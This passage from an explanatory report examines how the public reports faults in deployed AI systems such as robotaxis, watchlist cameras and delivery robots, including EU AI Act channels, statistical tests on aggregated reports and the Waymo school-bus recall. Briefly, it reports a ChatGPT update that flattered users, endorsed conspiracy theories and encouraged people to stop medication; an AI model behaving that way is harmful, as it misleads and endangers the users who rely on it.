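American shoppers' options depend much more on where they live. New York City's law lets customers sue over a missing sign, but a shop with a proper sign could make a false match without breaking that law. The FTC accepts reports from consumers and can act against a company, as it did with Rite Aid, but it does not resolve individual complaints.

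Bystanders have weaker rights than the shopper in all these cases. Someone who watches staff eject an innocent person can offer to be a witness or send the regulator a tip. The bystander cannot demand the shopper's data, for good privacy reasons.

### Complaints and incident reports under the EU's AI Act

Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces it. Bystanders can complain even if the system did not affect them. This right has applied since 2 August 2026.

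The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply and does not guarantee that each case will be investigated. A complaint must also concern a breach of the Act, and a false match is not necessarily a breach. A shopper could already complain about a missing notice for an age-estimating camera, but most duties for watchlist cameras do not begin until 2 December 2027.

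Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Providers normally have 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, but only 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A shop's wrongful ejection of one customer might therefore not have to be reported. Repeated misidentification of people from one ethnic group might count as a serious incident, but someone would have to notice the pattern. Because the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, it is unlikely to lead to reports about watchlist cameras before December 2027.

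The Act will also be of little help to people who see a faulty robotaxi in Europe, because it leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle safety laws. A witness would do better to contact the police, the operator or the national vehicle authority.

### A residents' form for delivery robots in Chicago

These systems often don't cover delivery robots. The robots travel mainly on pavements, so federal crash reporting for motor vehicles probably does not cover most of their faults. A robot may force a wheelchair user into the road without hitting anyone, and pedestrians may not know which city department is responsible.

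In Chicago, residents began to collect reports themselves. Josh Robertson, who lives in the Lincoln Park neighbourhood, started a petition in late 2025 asking the city to pause its delivery robot pilot until it had shared findings on safety and accessibility. Thousands of people signed it. The campaign also had an online form for describing incidents with the robots.

Such a form can collect accounts of near misses and blocked pavements that nobody has to report officially. It also puts similar experiences in one place, which may persuade a city councillor more than a single complaint would. But the organisers cannot stop a robot, obtain its recordings or require the company to respond. People who dislike the robots are more likely to find the form, so the number of reports cannot show how often the robots cause problems.

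A city could run a similar form with more authority. It could require companies to answer each report within a fixed time as a condition of their permits. It could also require contact details on every robot, as Virginia does.

### Faults that no channel handles well

Some faults are easy to report but unlikely to lead to any official action. If a robotaxi in Austin blocks a quiet street for 50 minutes, a witness can call 311 and see the incident on the dashboard the following week. But the city cannot regulate the company, the state is unlikely to act unless there is a risk of serious injury, and the federal order applies only if there is a crash. Any improvement would depend mostly on the company choosing to make it.

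A witness may not know who owns a fixed sensor, and so may not know where to report a problem with it. Someone who suspects that a box on a lamppost is miscounting pedestrians can call the council, but the box may belong to a university or a private company. If it has no label, the person who answers may not know whose it is either.

Missed detections are the hardest to report. If a spectator sees a knife on someone who has just walked through a weapons scanner, they will tell a guard or the police, who will deal with the person carrying it, but there may be no record that the scanner failed. The guard could send the time and entrance to the operator, which could then check whether the scanner had raised an alarm. People are unlikely to report a face scanner that misses someone on a police watchlist.

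## Checking reports and combining them into evidence

Austin publishes complaints about robotaxis without validating them, so its dashboard counts what people reported, which may differ from what the cars did. To turn a complaint into evidence, an investigator has to find the same event in a second record, such as the operator's logs, a street camera or another witness's video.

Precise details make that search much easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 robotaxis from one fleet pass an intersection every hour. A complaint about "Tuesday evening" could refer to any of the 60 or so cars that passed in four hours. A time accurate to within five minutes would narrow these to two or three cars, and a number plate would identify the exact one.

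| Detail | Use to an investigator | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Finds the right part of the logs | People report later and guess |
| Place | Narrows the search to nearby cars or cameras | A street name can cover several kilometres |
| Number plate or camera label | Identifies the machine | Many fixed sensors have no label |
| Video | Shows what happened in view | Filming often starts after the fault |
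| Operator's log | Confirms position, speed and software version | The operator usually controls access |
| Other people's reports | Support the first account | They may all come from one online video |

Several people may report the same event, so the investigator also has to remove duplicates before counting faults. A city could merge reports that give the same number plate, or that fall within 100 metres and 15 minutes of each other. Wider limits would merge two cars that stalled one after the other, and narrower ones would count a long stall several times. The original reports are still worth keeping, because three people who saw the car themselves are more convincing than one, although reports from people who only watched the same clip online add no evidence beyond the clip.

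### Edited and AI-generated video

Video is usually the best evidence a bystander can offer, but people can now fake it easily. Lead Stories' *Videos Of Medical Robots Run Away From Reality* (2026) reports that many viral clips of runaway medical robots were AI-generated. A month later, another clip appeared to show a Tesla Roadster jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge and back onto it. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of Tesla Roadster Jumping Off Golden Gate Bridge Is AI-Generated* (2026) reports that an online tool rated the video more than 99% likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories also found no news reports of the stunt, which would have required closing the bridge.

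Neither case involved a complaint to a regulator. But a video of a car standing still at a green light would be much easier to fake convincingly than one of a car leaping off a bridge. Searching for news reports would not help to check it, because journalists ignore most real stalls.

Detection tools have the same weakness as observers looking for rare faults. If 20 of 1,000 videos sent to a city were fake, a tool that caught 95% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine videos would flag 19 fake videos and about ten genuine ones. Staff should therefore check a flagged video rather than delete it.

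Genuine footage can mislead too. Someone might cut the 20 seconds in which a police officer told the car to stop, or post last year's video as new. A tool that looks for AI-generated images would probably miss both. Investigators can ask for the original file, which normally records when the video was taken, and look for a second video from another angle.

Operators can also use the possibility of fakes as an excuse to dismiss genuine videos. The car's logs could settle many of these disputes if someone outside the company can see them.

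### The operator's control of the logs

Logs are good evidence of where a car was and how fast it was moving, but weaker evidence of what was around it. If the software failed to detect a cyclist, its list of detected objects will not include the cyclist, so an investigator would also need the raw camera recording.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares the organisations that might collect reports about an AI system. The company that runs the system has the fullest information, such as the dates of software updates, and can fix what it finds. But it can also define the problem too narrowly or ignore the results. An outside group has almost no information beyond the reports and cannot change the system, though it can put pressure on the company through the media or the courts.

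An operator can therefore release recordings that show its car behaved correctly and withhold the others. A regulator with the power to demand data, such as California's DMV, could reduce this problem by picking complaints at random and requesting the logs for each one. If 40 of 50 sampled complaints matched the logs, the regulator could estimate that 80% of all complaints were accurate, give or take 11 percentage points.

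### Ordinary people who find faults in AI systems

People without technical training have often found faults that developers missed. In 2021 Hong Shen and colleagues named this "everyday algorithm auditing". According to Dai and colleagues' summary of that research, somebody posts a problem on social media and others help to confirm it, drawing on their cultural background and their experience of using the system. In April 2025, for example, users complained that an update to ChatGPT had made it endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

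Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, tried to make this process more systematic. They trained software to detect whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses, and it was right more than 99% of the time. Online workers then looked at pictures the software had got wrong and wrote a sentence on why it might have failed. A program called Deblinder grouped similar descriptions so that a developer could spot a possible recurring problem, find more pictures of the same kind and test whether the software failed on those too.

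Ten AI practitioners found consistent faults using Deblinder. The glasses detector improved when the researchers retrained it with more pictures of the kinds the practitioners had identified.

A developer can often find an ordinary software bug from one good report, because the report may include the steps that cause it and a record of the code that failed. Cabrera and colleagues explain that a single wrong answer from a machine-learning system may be a random error, so developers need many examples of the same failure. They conclude that their method suits systems whose input people can understand and whose output they can see. Anyone can tell from a photograph whether the software correctly detected glasses, but a passer-by near a police camera can't make a similar check because they see neither the watchlist nor the match.

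In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. Over three weeks, the participants used a website of the same name to compare images side by side, report what they found, and discuss and verify one another's reports. The researchers then interviewed ten industry practitioners, who found the results insightful and could imagine using the system in their own work.

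The participants' main advantage was that they could experiment. In a preliminary study, one person looked at images for the prompt "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in the objects that the system showed with people, and tried the prompt again with "in the U.S." and "in Africa" added. Two others mostly stuck to the researchers' examples. Listing typical faults on a report form may therefore help people get started, but it may also discourage them from reporting anything else.

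Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that practitioners also want to reproduce a failure after a repair, to check whether the repair worked.

Bystanders can rarely reproduce a failure they saw. Suppose a robotaxi's software makes a particular mistake on 5% of its approaches to a crossing. Someone would have to watch 59 approaches to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. A chatbot user could try a prompt 59 times in an afternoon, but a resident who sees three robotaxis a day at the crossing would need almost three weeks, and the company might update the software in the meantime.

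The chatbot user can also change one word of a prompt and keep everything else the same, whereas a pedestrian cannot make the same car approach again without the glare, the parked van or the other pedestrians. The pedestrian therefore cannot tell which of them caused the car's error. The WeAudit results are good evidence that ordinary people can investigate a system they control, but weak evidence that they can diagnose one they meet in the street.

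Fixed equipment that reacts visibly is an exception. The students at Waterloo could tape over a hole in a vending machine and check whether it still detected people. For a moving car or a camera that gives no visible response, repeated observations have to come from many people who each saw one event.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a general method for combining such accounts. People affected by a particular system report their own experiences of it. An administrator combines the reports over time to assess how the system behaves, and acts if the reports show certain patterns.

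They give four examples, of which only the vaccine scheme, the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), is an established public database.

| System | Who reports | Who runs the scheme | Pattern that prompts action | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (in use) | Patients | US health agencies | One side effect appears unusually often | Further research and public warnings |
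| A bank's loan software (hypothetical) | Loan applicants | A non-profit group | One group suffers more refusals | A discrimination case |
| AI that writes notes of medical appointments (studied in a hospital system) | Healthcare workers | The hospital system | The same clinically important error recurs | Feedback to the maker and guidance for staff |
| ChatGPT (speculative) | Users | OpenAI | Dangerous behaviour is widespread | Return to an earlier version |

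A city could similarly compare each intersection's share of reported robotaxi stalls with its share of robotaxi traffic, and ask the state to investigate any intersection where the share of stalls was disproportionately high. Each report would need to include a time and place, which the medical scheme doesn't require.

A single report can be enough when the fault is obvious, as in the video of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In less obvious cases, a bad experience may be a random error, and the person who had it may not know whether it has happened to others. In early 2021, doctors described individual patients who developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers had to analyse many reports together to show that the extra risk was mainly among young men.

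Collecting reports in one place does not guarantee that anyone will look for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to the banks concerned, which have to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or new law that had resulted from analysing them together. The city of Austin also passes complaints to robotaxi companies, which may not compare them.

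The method has weaknesses that better statistics cannot fully remove. Few people may bother to report, and opponents of a company may flood the scheme with complaints. An outside group may run out of money. Several projects that monitored apps for gig workers have struggled to survive. Even when the reports show a clear pattern, the company may not have to act on it.

### A test for groups that suffer more faults

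A separate paper describes how to tell whether an excess of reports from one group is more than chance. The test by Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, is sequential, which means that the administrator can check the results after every report instead of waiting for a fixed number. It works as follows:

1. The administrator lists the groups to watch, such as neighbourhoods or age bands, and finds each group's share of everyone the system deals with.
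2. The administrator decides how large an excess matters. This is the factor β. With β = 1 any excess counts, and with β = 2 a group must supply more than twice its share of reports.
3. When a report arrives, the administrator adds one to the count for every group the person belongs to.
4. The administrator compares each count with a threshold, which rises as reports accumulate.
5. If a count reaches the threshold, the administrator flags that group for investigation. Otherwise the test continues with the next report.

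In one version of the test, the threshold after t reports is

t × β × μ + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(G × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))

Here μ is the group's share of the population, G is the number of groups, and α is the acceptable chance of ever wrongly flagging any group. The first term is the expected number of reports from a group whose excess is exactly β, and the second is a margin for chance. C can be ½, which gives a strict guarantee, or √(βμ(1 − βμ)), which gives an approximate one but needs fewer reports.

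The margin has to be wider than in an ordinary test because the administrator checks after every report, and each check is another opportunity to mistake a chance excess for a real one. Watching more groups also adds opportunities, which is why the formula includes G.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a face recognition system makes 20% of its scans in one area. People send 40 reports of wrongful stops, and 18 come from that area. If the risk per scan and the willingness to report were the same everywhere, the area would supply about eight. The standard deviation is √(40 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 2.53, so the excess is

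z = (18 − 8) / 2.53 ≈ 3.95

An excess of almost four standard deviations would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

But residents of the area may simply report more readily, and the differences between neighbourhoods in New York's tree reports make that plausible. If they report twice as readily as everyone else, their expected share of the reports is

(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 1/3

The expected count for the area is then 13.3 of the 40 reports, and z falls to about 1.6, just short of the 1.645 that a one-sided test at the 5% level requires. The area might still have a problem. Its rate per scan is about 64% higher than elsewhere, even after halving its 18 reports because people there report more readily, but 40 reports are too few to rule out chance.

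The table shows how many of the 40 reports would have to come from the area for the approximate version of the sequential test to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

| Situation | Expected | Needed for an alarm | Are 18 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check after 40 reports | 8 | 13 | Yes |
| One check, residents report twice as readily | 13.3 | 19 | No |
| Check after every report, one area | 8 | 18 | Yes |
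| Check after every report, five areas | 8 | 19 | No |
| Check after every report, one area, residents report twice as readily | 13.3 | 25 | No |

Duplicates can also create a false excess. If nine of the area's 18 reports concerned the same stop, the area would have only ten separate incidents out of 32 in total. The expected number would be 6.4, and z would again be about 1.6.

Dai and colleagues also describe a version that works like a bet. The administrator starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that each new report will come from the area. In a simple form, each report from the area increases the money by 40%, and each report from elsewhere reduces it by 10%. Those odds are fair if the area supplies 20% of reports, so the money is unlikely to grow much unless the area supplies more.

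After 18 reports from the area and 22 from elsewhere, the administrator would have 1.4¹⁸ × 0.9²², or about $42. The alarm sounds at $20 for one area and at $100 for five, so $42 would set it off for one area but not for five, the same conclusion as in the table. The researchers' version also adjusts the size of the bet after each report.

To allow for differences in reporting, the administrator must assume a limit on them. If a group reports at most b times as readily as the average, and the test shows that it supplies at least β times its share of reports, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. For example, if β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 40% above average. A city cannot determine b from the reports alone, though repeat reports about the same incidents might help it estimate b.

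The researchers tried the tests on the myocarditis reports in VAERS, in the order they arrived. With 29 groups and β = 2, the fastest version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 reports, on 22 February 2021. The betting version flagged the same group after 61 reports, on 23 March. Both versions needed few reports, but the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for, and the excess was large.

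A smaller difference takes far more reports to detect. The researchers also simulated complaints from people refused mortgages by three large American lenders, to find groups whose members were often refused despite having healthy finances. With β = 1.2, the betting version needed an average of about 400 to 640 reports, depending on who was most likely to complain. With β = 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400. The complaints about 172 Waymo incidents in Austin would probably be too few to reveal a modest difference between neighbourhoods.

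In the simulations, unrepresentative complaints also distorted the test's results. When the applicants in the worst financial position were the most likely to complain, the fastest version with β = 1.6 flagged groups whose true risk averaged only 5% above the norm.

For public systems, the hardest part of the test may be the first step, finding out who was exposed to the system. Health agencies know roughly how many people in each age group have had a vaccine, but outsiders seldom know whom a camera has scanned. This lack of information made it hard to judge whether the Metropolitan Police's false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people. An operator could make the test possible by publishing the number of scans or the distance driven in each area, without releasing any individual's data.

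### Incident databases

The best-known public collections of AI failures are much less suited to such tests. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 reports attached to them. Each incident had between one and 58 reports, with an average of about five. Editors group the reports by incident, so a reader can avoid counting a widely covered failure more than once.

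However, these reports are mostly news articles, which anyone can submit through a web form. A bystander's experience therefore usually enters the database only if a journalist has written about it. A robotaxi that hits a well-known cat is likely to be included, but a face scanner that misses somebody almost certainly won't be. The number of articles also depends on how interesting the story is, so it is a poor measure of how often a fault occurs or how serious it is.

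Critics cited by Richards and colleagues object that news coverage rarely contains enough technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. The database was inspired by aviation, where specialist investigators examine accidents and publish what they find. Regulators also published investigations of the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, which allowed a researcher to identify 24 sources of risk. Most incidents in the database have no such investigations.

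The database's editors have tried to fill this gap by recording responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since they started include a response. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism and argue that the database is more useful for studying how companies and society react to failures. They also warn that its statistics are not representative.

Automatic collection produces more entries but still depends on news coverage. The OECD's monitor uses language models to find incidents in the press and had catalogued more than 17,000 by 2026 (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, *Move Fast and Mend Things*, 2026). The monitor's summary may also conflict with the operator's account, as in the Dulwich case, so anyone counting false matches would have to investigate such cases individually.

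### Social media

People can post about a fault without waiting for a journalist. Rowe and colleagues collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or worries about it, and sorted them into categories. Changes in a product sometimes led to a surge of posts within days, much faster than an incident database could have recorded them.

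The results are less encouraging for faults in public spaces. Only 6,011 of the posts, about 1%, concerned failures of autonomous vehicles and navigation. That category includes driver-assistance systems, so some of these posts probably came from drivers complaining about their own cars. More than 70% of all the posts described harm to the person posting, whereas bystanders usually describe something they saw happen.

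The method probably missed many bystanders, so 1% may be too low. The researchers chose the forums with the highest proportion of posts about harm from AI, which would tend to exclude a city's general forum, where a resident might complain about a stalled robotaxi. They also left out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words, so they would have missed a video of a Waymo blocking a bus if it had only a one-line caption.

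In a check of 100 posts, the filter found 97% of those about harm from AI, but only 70% of the posts it accepted were relevant. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers did not verify that the events in the posts had happened, and they sensibly present the posts as early warnings that need further investigation.

Popularity also skews which failures get reported. Dai and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's flattery was easy to turn into a funny or shocking post, and that it affected users of all kinds. A robotaxi driving into a flooded street would probably attract attention for similar reasons, but a pedestrian signal that adds four seconds to each wait would not, even if it delayed thousands of people every day.

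A city could adapt the method to its own local forums and include short captions and videos. This would be cheap, since the computing for the whole Reddit study cost about $3,500. Staff would still have to trace each post to a time, place and vehicle, and merge duplicates, before counting the reports.

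## What reports from the public have changed

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. A witness recorded it, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Car Illegally Passes Stopped School Bus in Atlanta*, and WXIA-TV aired video of the car that month, according to Michigan Public. Over the next 14 months, Waymo changed its software and issued a recall, and two federal agencies opened investigations. NHTSA's published documents show where the video made a difference and where other evidence mattered more.

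American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and a stop sign is extended from its side. The Waymo in Atlanta approached from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop sign on the other side. Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, the lights and sign were not visible from there, and the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Even if that is right, most drivers would wait if they saw children getting off a stationary school bus.

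### What prompted the federal inquiry

News accounts differ on why NHTSA got involved. Good Morning America credited recordings from school bus cameras in Austin, while NewsNation credited a viral phone video from Atlanta.

NHTSA's documents support the second account. The agency opened its inquiry on 17 October 2025. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the prompt as "Media Reports" and lists a single incident, in Atlanta on 22 September. In a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA repeated that it had acted after a media report of one incident. Austin's school district did not write to Waymo about the pattern there until 29 October, 12 days after the inquiry began.

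The opening document lists no incidents from complaints to NHTSA or from the manufacturer, so the bystander's evidence seems to have reached the agency through the news.

One incident was enough because the fault was obvious and the fleet was large. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. It was right. Atlanta's public schools eventually reported six cases, the first of them in May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*

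### The search through Austin's bus cameras

The Atlanta case also led officials in Austin to review video from cameras on their school buses, and they found Waymos illegally passing the buses. Bus drivers had not told the school district's police about any of these incidents, assistant chief Travis Pickford said, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

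Those cameras automatically send suspected violations to a contractor, BusPatrol, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district then posts a ticket to the vehicle's owner. It had already sent several to Waymo, and its October letter asked the company to pay $2,100 in outstanding fines. So the evidence was in the district's files before anyone there recognised the pattern, which would have been easy to miss. By late November the district had recorded 19 violations by Waymos, and it had posted more than 6,700 tickets to all drivers since August, or roughly 350 tickets for every Waymo violation.

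| Date | Violations recorded in Austin since August 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | 12 | The district asked Waymo to fix the problem |
| 5 November 2025 | 14 | Waymo told the district it had updated its software |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads at school bus times |
| Early December 2025 | 20 | Waymo decided on a recall and filed it |
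| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Violations continued, and a second federal agency began investigating |

The figure for 5 November follows from Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), in which the district stated that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo's assurance. The last figure is from School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Education Week (2026) reports 23.

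### The software update and the recall

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars are programmed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on.

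According to the company, its own monitoring found the first such event, on 22 September. The Atlanta video has the same date, but the report does not name the city. In October, engineers studying a rise in the number of cars passing school buses identified the cause. A safety committee approved an update on 30 October, and the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

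The committee met the day after Austin sent its first letter. By then, the engineers had already found the problem and written a fix, and Waymo's report does not mention the letter. The letter may have led the committee to act sooner, or it may have made no difference.

The evidence of outside influence on the recall is better. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited Austin's 19 cases in an email to Waymo and asked whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided to issue one eight days later and filed it on 10 December. But it had been assessing the risk since 30 October and might have reached the same decision without the email.

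The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but Waymo owned all of them and had finished updating their software three weeks earlier, so the recall installed no new software. Its main effect was a public record of the fault and the repair, which NHTSA could later compare with how the cars behaved.

### Violations after the update

Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district cited five violations after 5 November as proof that the update had failed. Those violations are weak evidence, because the latest was on 14 November and some cars did not have the new software until the 17th.

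The later violations are more informative. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

Austin recorded five violations in the roughly five school weeks between 20 November and mid-January. The earlier rate was 1.5 a week. At that rate, five school weeks would bring 7.5 violations on average, and five or fewer about 24% of the time. The problem had therefore not gone away, but the counts are too small to show whether it had become less common.

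Some violations probably had causes that the update did not address. The software change that Waymo blamed was not widely used until mid-September, but Atlanta's first violation was in May and Austin's was in August. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, while the two districts had recorded 25 violations by 20 November.

A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. A Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out.

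The car had stopped correctly and a remote worker had given it the wrong answer, but anyone watching would have blamed the software. The bus cameras could not have shown the worker's mistake either, so investigators needed the record of the exchange between the car and the worker.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, after Austin documented repeated violations, according to Education Week. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymos, to find out whether the 2025 update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

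That doesn't prove the update failed, because the period after it was much longer. Schools were open for roughly 13 weeks between August 2025 and the end of the update, and for about 35 weeks between then and November 2026. If the update had cut incidents from ten a week to four, there would still have been 130 before it and 140 after it. The fleet also grew, which would add incidents even if each car drove better. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If its account is complete, the problem may have become much rarer, at least in districts with cameras.

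### What each source of evidence contributed

| Source | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| The bystander's video | A Waymo had passed a stopped bus | How often this happened, and why |
| Austin's bus cameras | At least 24 violations in one district in five months | Violations elsewhere, the cause, and how often Waymos stopped correctly |
| Waymo's records | A software cause for some cases and a remote worker's mistake in another | Whatever the company and the regulators keep confidential |

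The bystander revealed the fault, and the bus cameras showed that it kept happening. Each would have been a poor substitute for the other, because the cameras had recorded Waymos for weeks before anybody in the district looked for them in the footage, and one person with a phone would have had to follow hundreds of buses to count the violations.

This division of labour depends on cameras that someone installed for another purpose. Austin has them on all 519 of its buses to catch human drivers. In Georgia, where Waymo serves Atlanta and part of DeKalb County, the DeKalb County school district had no reports of Waymos passing its buses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That is reassuring only if the district has a good way of recording violations. No comparable camera network exists for robotaxis that block driveways or creep into crossings.

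Outside reports matter less when a driverless car hits someone, because federal rules require the company to report the crash. Waymo did so after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, according to NHTSA (2026). The crash-reporting order did not cover the school bus cases that Waymo linked to its fault, because none of them involved a collision.

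### Tesla's first robotaxis

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, and videos of driving errors appeared online almost at once. In one, a car drove briefly on the wrong side of the road. Within days NHTSA said it knew of the incidents and was asking Tesla about them.

The videos clearly prompted those questions, but invited passengers who were filming the whole trip anyway made many of them. A pedestrian would probably have been too slow to film an error that lasted a few seconds. NHTSA was also watching Tesla closely before the launch. It had been investigating the company's driver-assistance software since 2024 and had sent it questions about the robotaxi plans in May. The agency might have taken longer to contact an unknown company.

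### Robotaxis in freeway work zones

In 2026 a passenger's video became the best-known evidence of robotaxis driving into freeway construction sites. The passenger posted it on 19 May, the day Waymo's suspension of freeway driving took effect, according to Auto Connected Car's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026). It is unclear whether the video or the suspension came first.

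Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) does not mention a passenger. The company recorded one car entering a closed work zone in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April. It temporarily restricted freeway driving and took steps to make its cars avoid planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. A safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

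Waymo therefore had records of 13 events in two states, while the video showed only one trip. It restricted freeway driving because of the April events, a month before the video appeared. The video may have put pressure on Waymo to recall 3,871 vehicles, which it decided to do in June, but the record of its meetings contains no evidence of such pressure.

Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June with new software, but it issued another recall in November over closed freeway lanes. California's DMV had already ordered it off the state's freeways, 11 days after the widely viewed encounter with patrol cars. The DMV may act on public videos, but the police officers in that encounter could also have reported what happened.

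### Blocked fire engines and ambulances

Firefighters, police and ambulance crews had complained for years about driverless cars obstructing emergency vehicles before NHTSA told developers in July 2026 to deal with the problem. These crews made many of the early complaints about robotaxis in Austin.

Unlike a passer-by, these reporters meet the same fault repeatedly, know what a car should do at a fire, and have direct access to the company. According to NewsNation, an Austin police lieutenant leads monthly meetings with Waymo, where police have described cars that ignored officers' directions when the traffic light was green.

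The public contributed some striking evidence, such as the video of a Waymo blocking an ambulance after the mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. It is hard to say how much such videos added to the pressure from emergency services. San Francisco's records of the December 2025 power cut, for example, came from residents, dispatchers and fire department leaders.

### Why striking reports cannot give a failure rate

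Judging Waymo by videos can mislead, because human drivers also pass stopped school buses and few of them appear on the news. In the case on 12 January, six vehicles passed the stopped bus that morning, according to the NTSB, and five of them had human drivers. The sixth was a Waymo. Georgia's highway safety office estimates that about 9,000 drivers in the state pass stopped school buses every day, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025).

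Waymos accounted for about 0.28% of the bus violations in Austin. Whether that is high or low depends on their share of the traffic around stopped buses. If their share was 0.1%, they broke the law almost three times as often as the average vehicle, but if it was 1%, they broke it just over a quarter as often.

The number of times Waymos met a stopped bus would be even more useful, because videos of violations can't show whether Waymos pass illegally more often than human drivers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers illegally pass 2% of the stopped buses they meet. If Waymos in Austin met 150 stopped buses a week, the 1.5 violations a week that the district recorded would be a rate of 1%, half the human rate. If they met only 30, the rate would be 5%, more than double the human rate.

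Crash-rate comparisons avoid this problem because they divide crashes by distance driven or a similar measure of exposure. Waymo's chief safety officer told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That is the company's own figure, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also published a comparison in 2026 that favoured Waymo.

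Waymos could have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault around school buses. Cars meet stopped buses on a tiny fraction of their journeys, and most illegal passes do not cause a collision, so the fault could continue for months without affecting the crash figures. An average can also hide a fault that mainly endangers children. The videos are better than the crash comparisons at revealing specific faults, though the comparisons are much better evidence of whether Waymos are safer overall.

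A robotaxi's mistake is also worth investigating even if humans make it more often. Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people who receive a ticket tend not to reoffend, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet may all run the same software, so a single report can reveal a fault in thousands of cars, which one good repair can correct.

### Confidential totals

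Regulators can ask companies for the missing numbers. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked how the company had first learned of each incident and, if someone had complained, through which channel. Waymo risked fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it refused to answer. The school district could only send letters and $300 tickets.

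The public cannot see the most important results. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked both the number of incidents from the manufacturer and the total as confidential in the document that opened the November 2026 query. The document listed eight citations from Austin's school district, fewer than half of the 19 violations the district had documented a year earlier, and the blog could not explain the difference.

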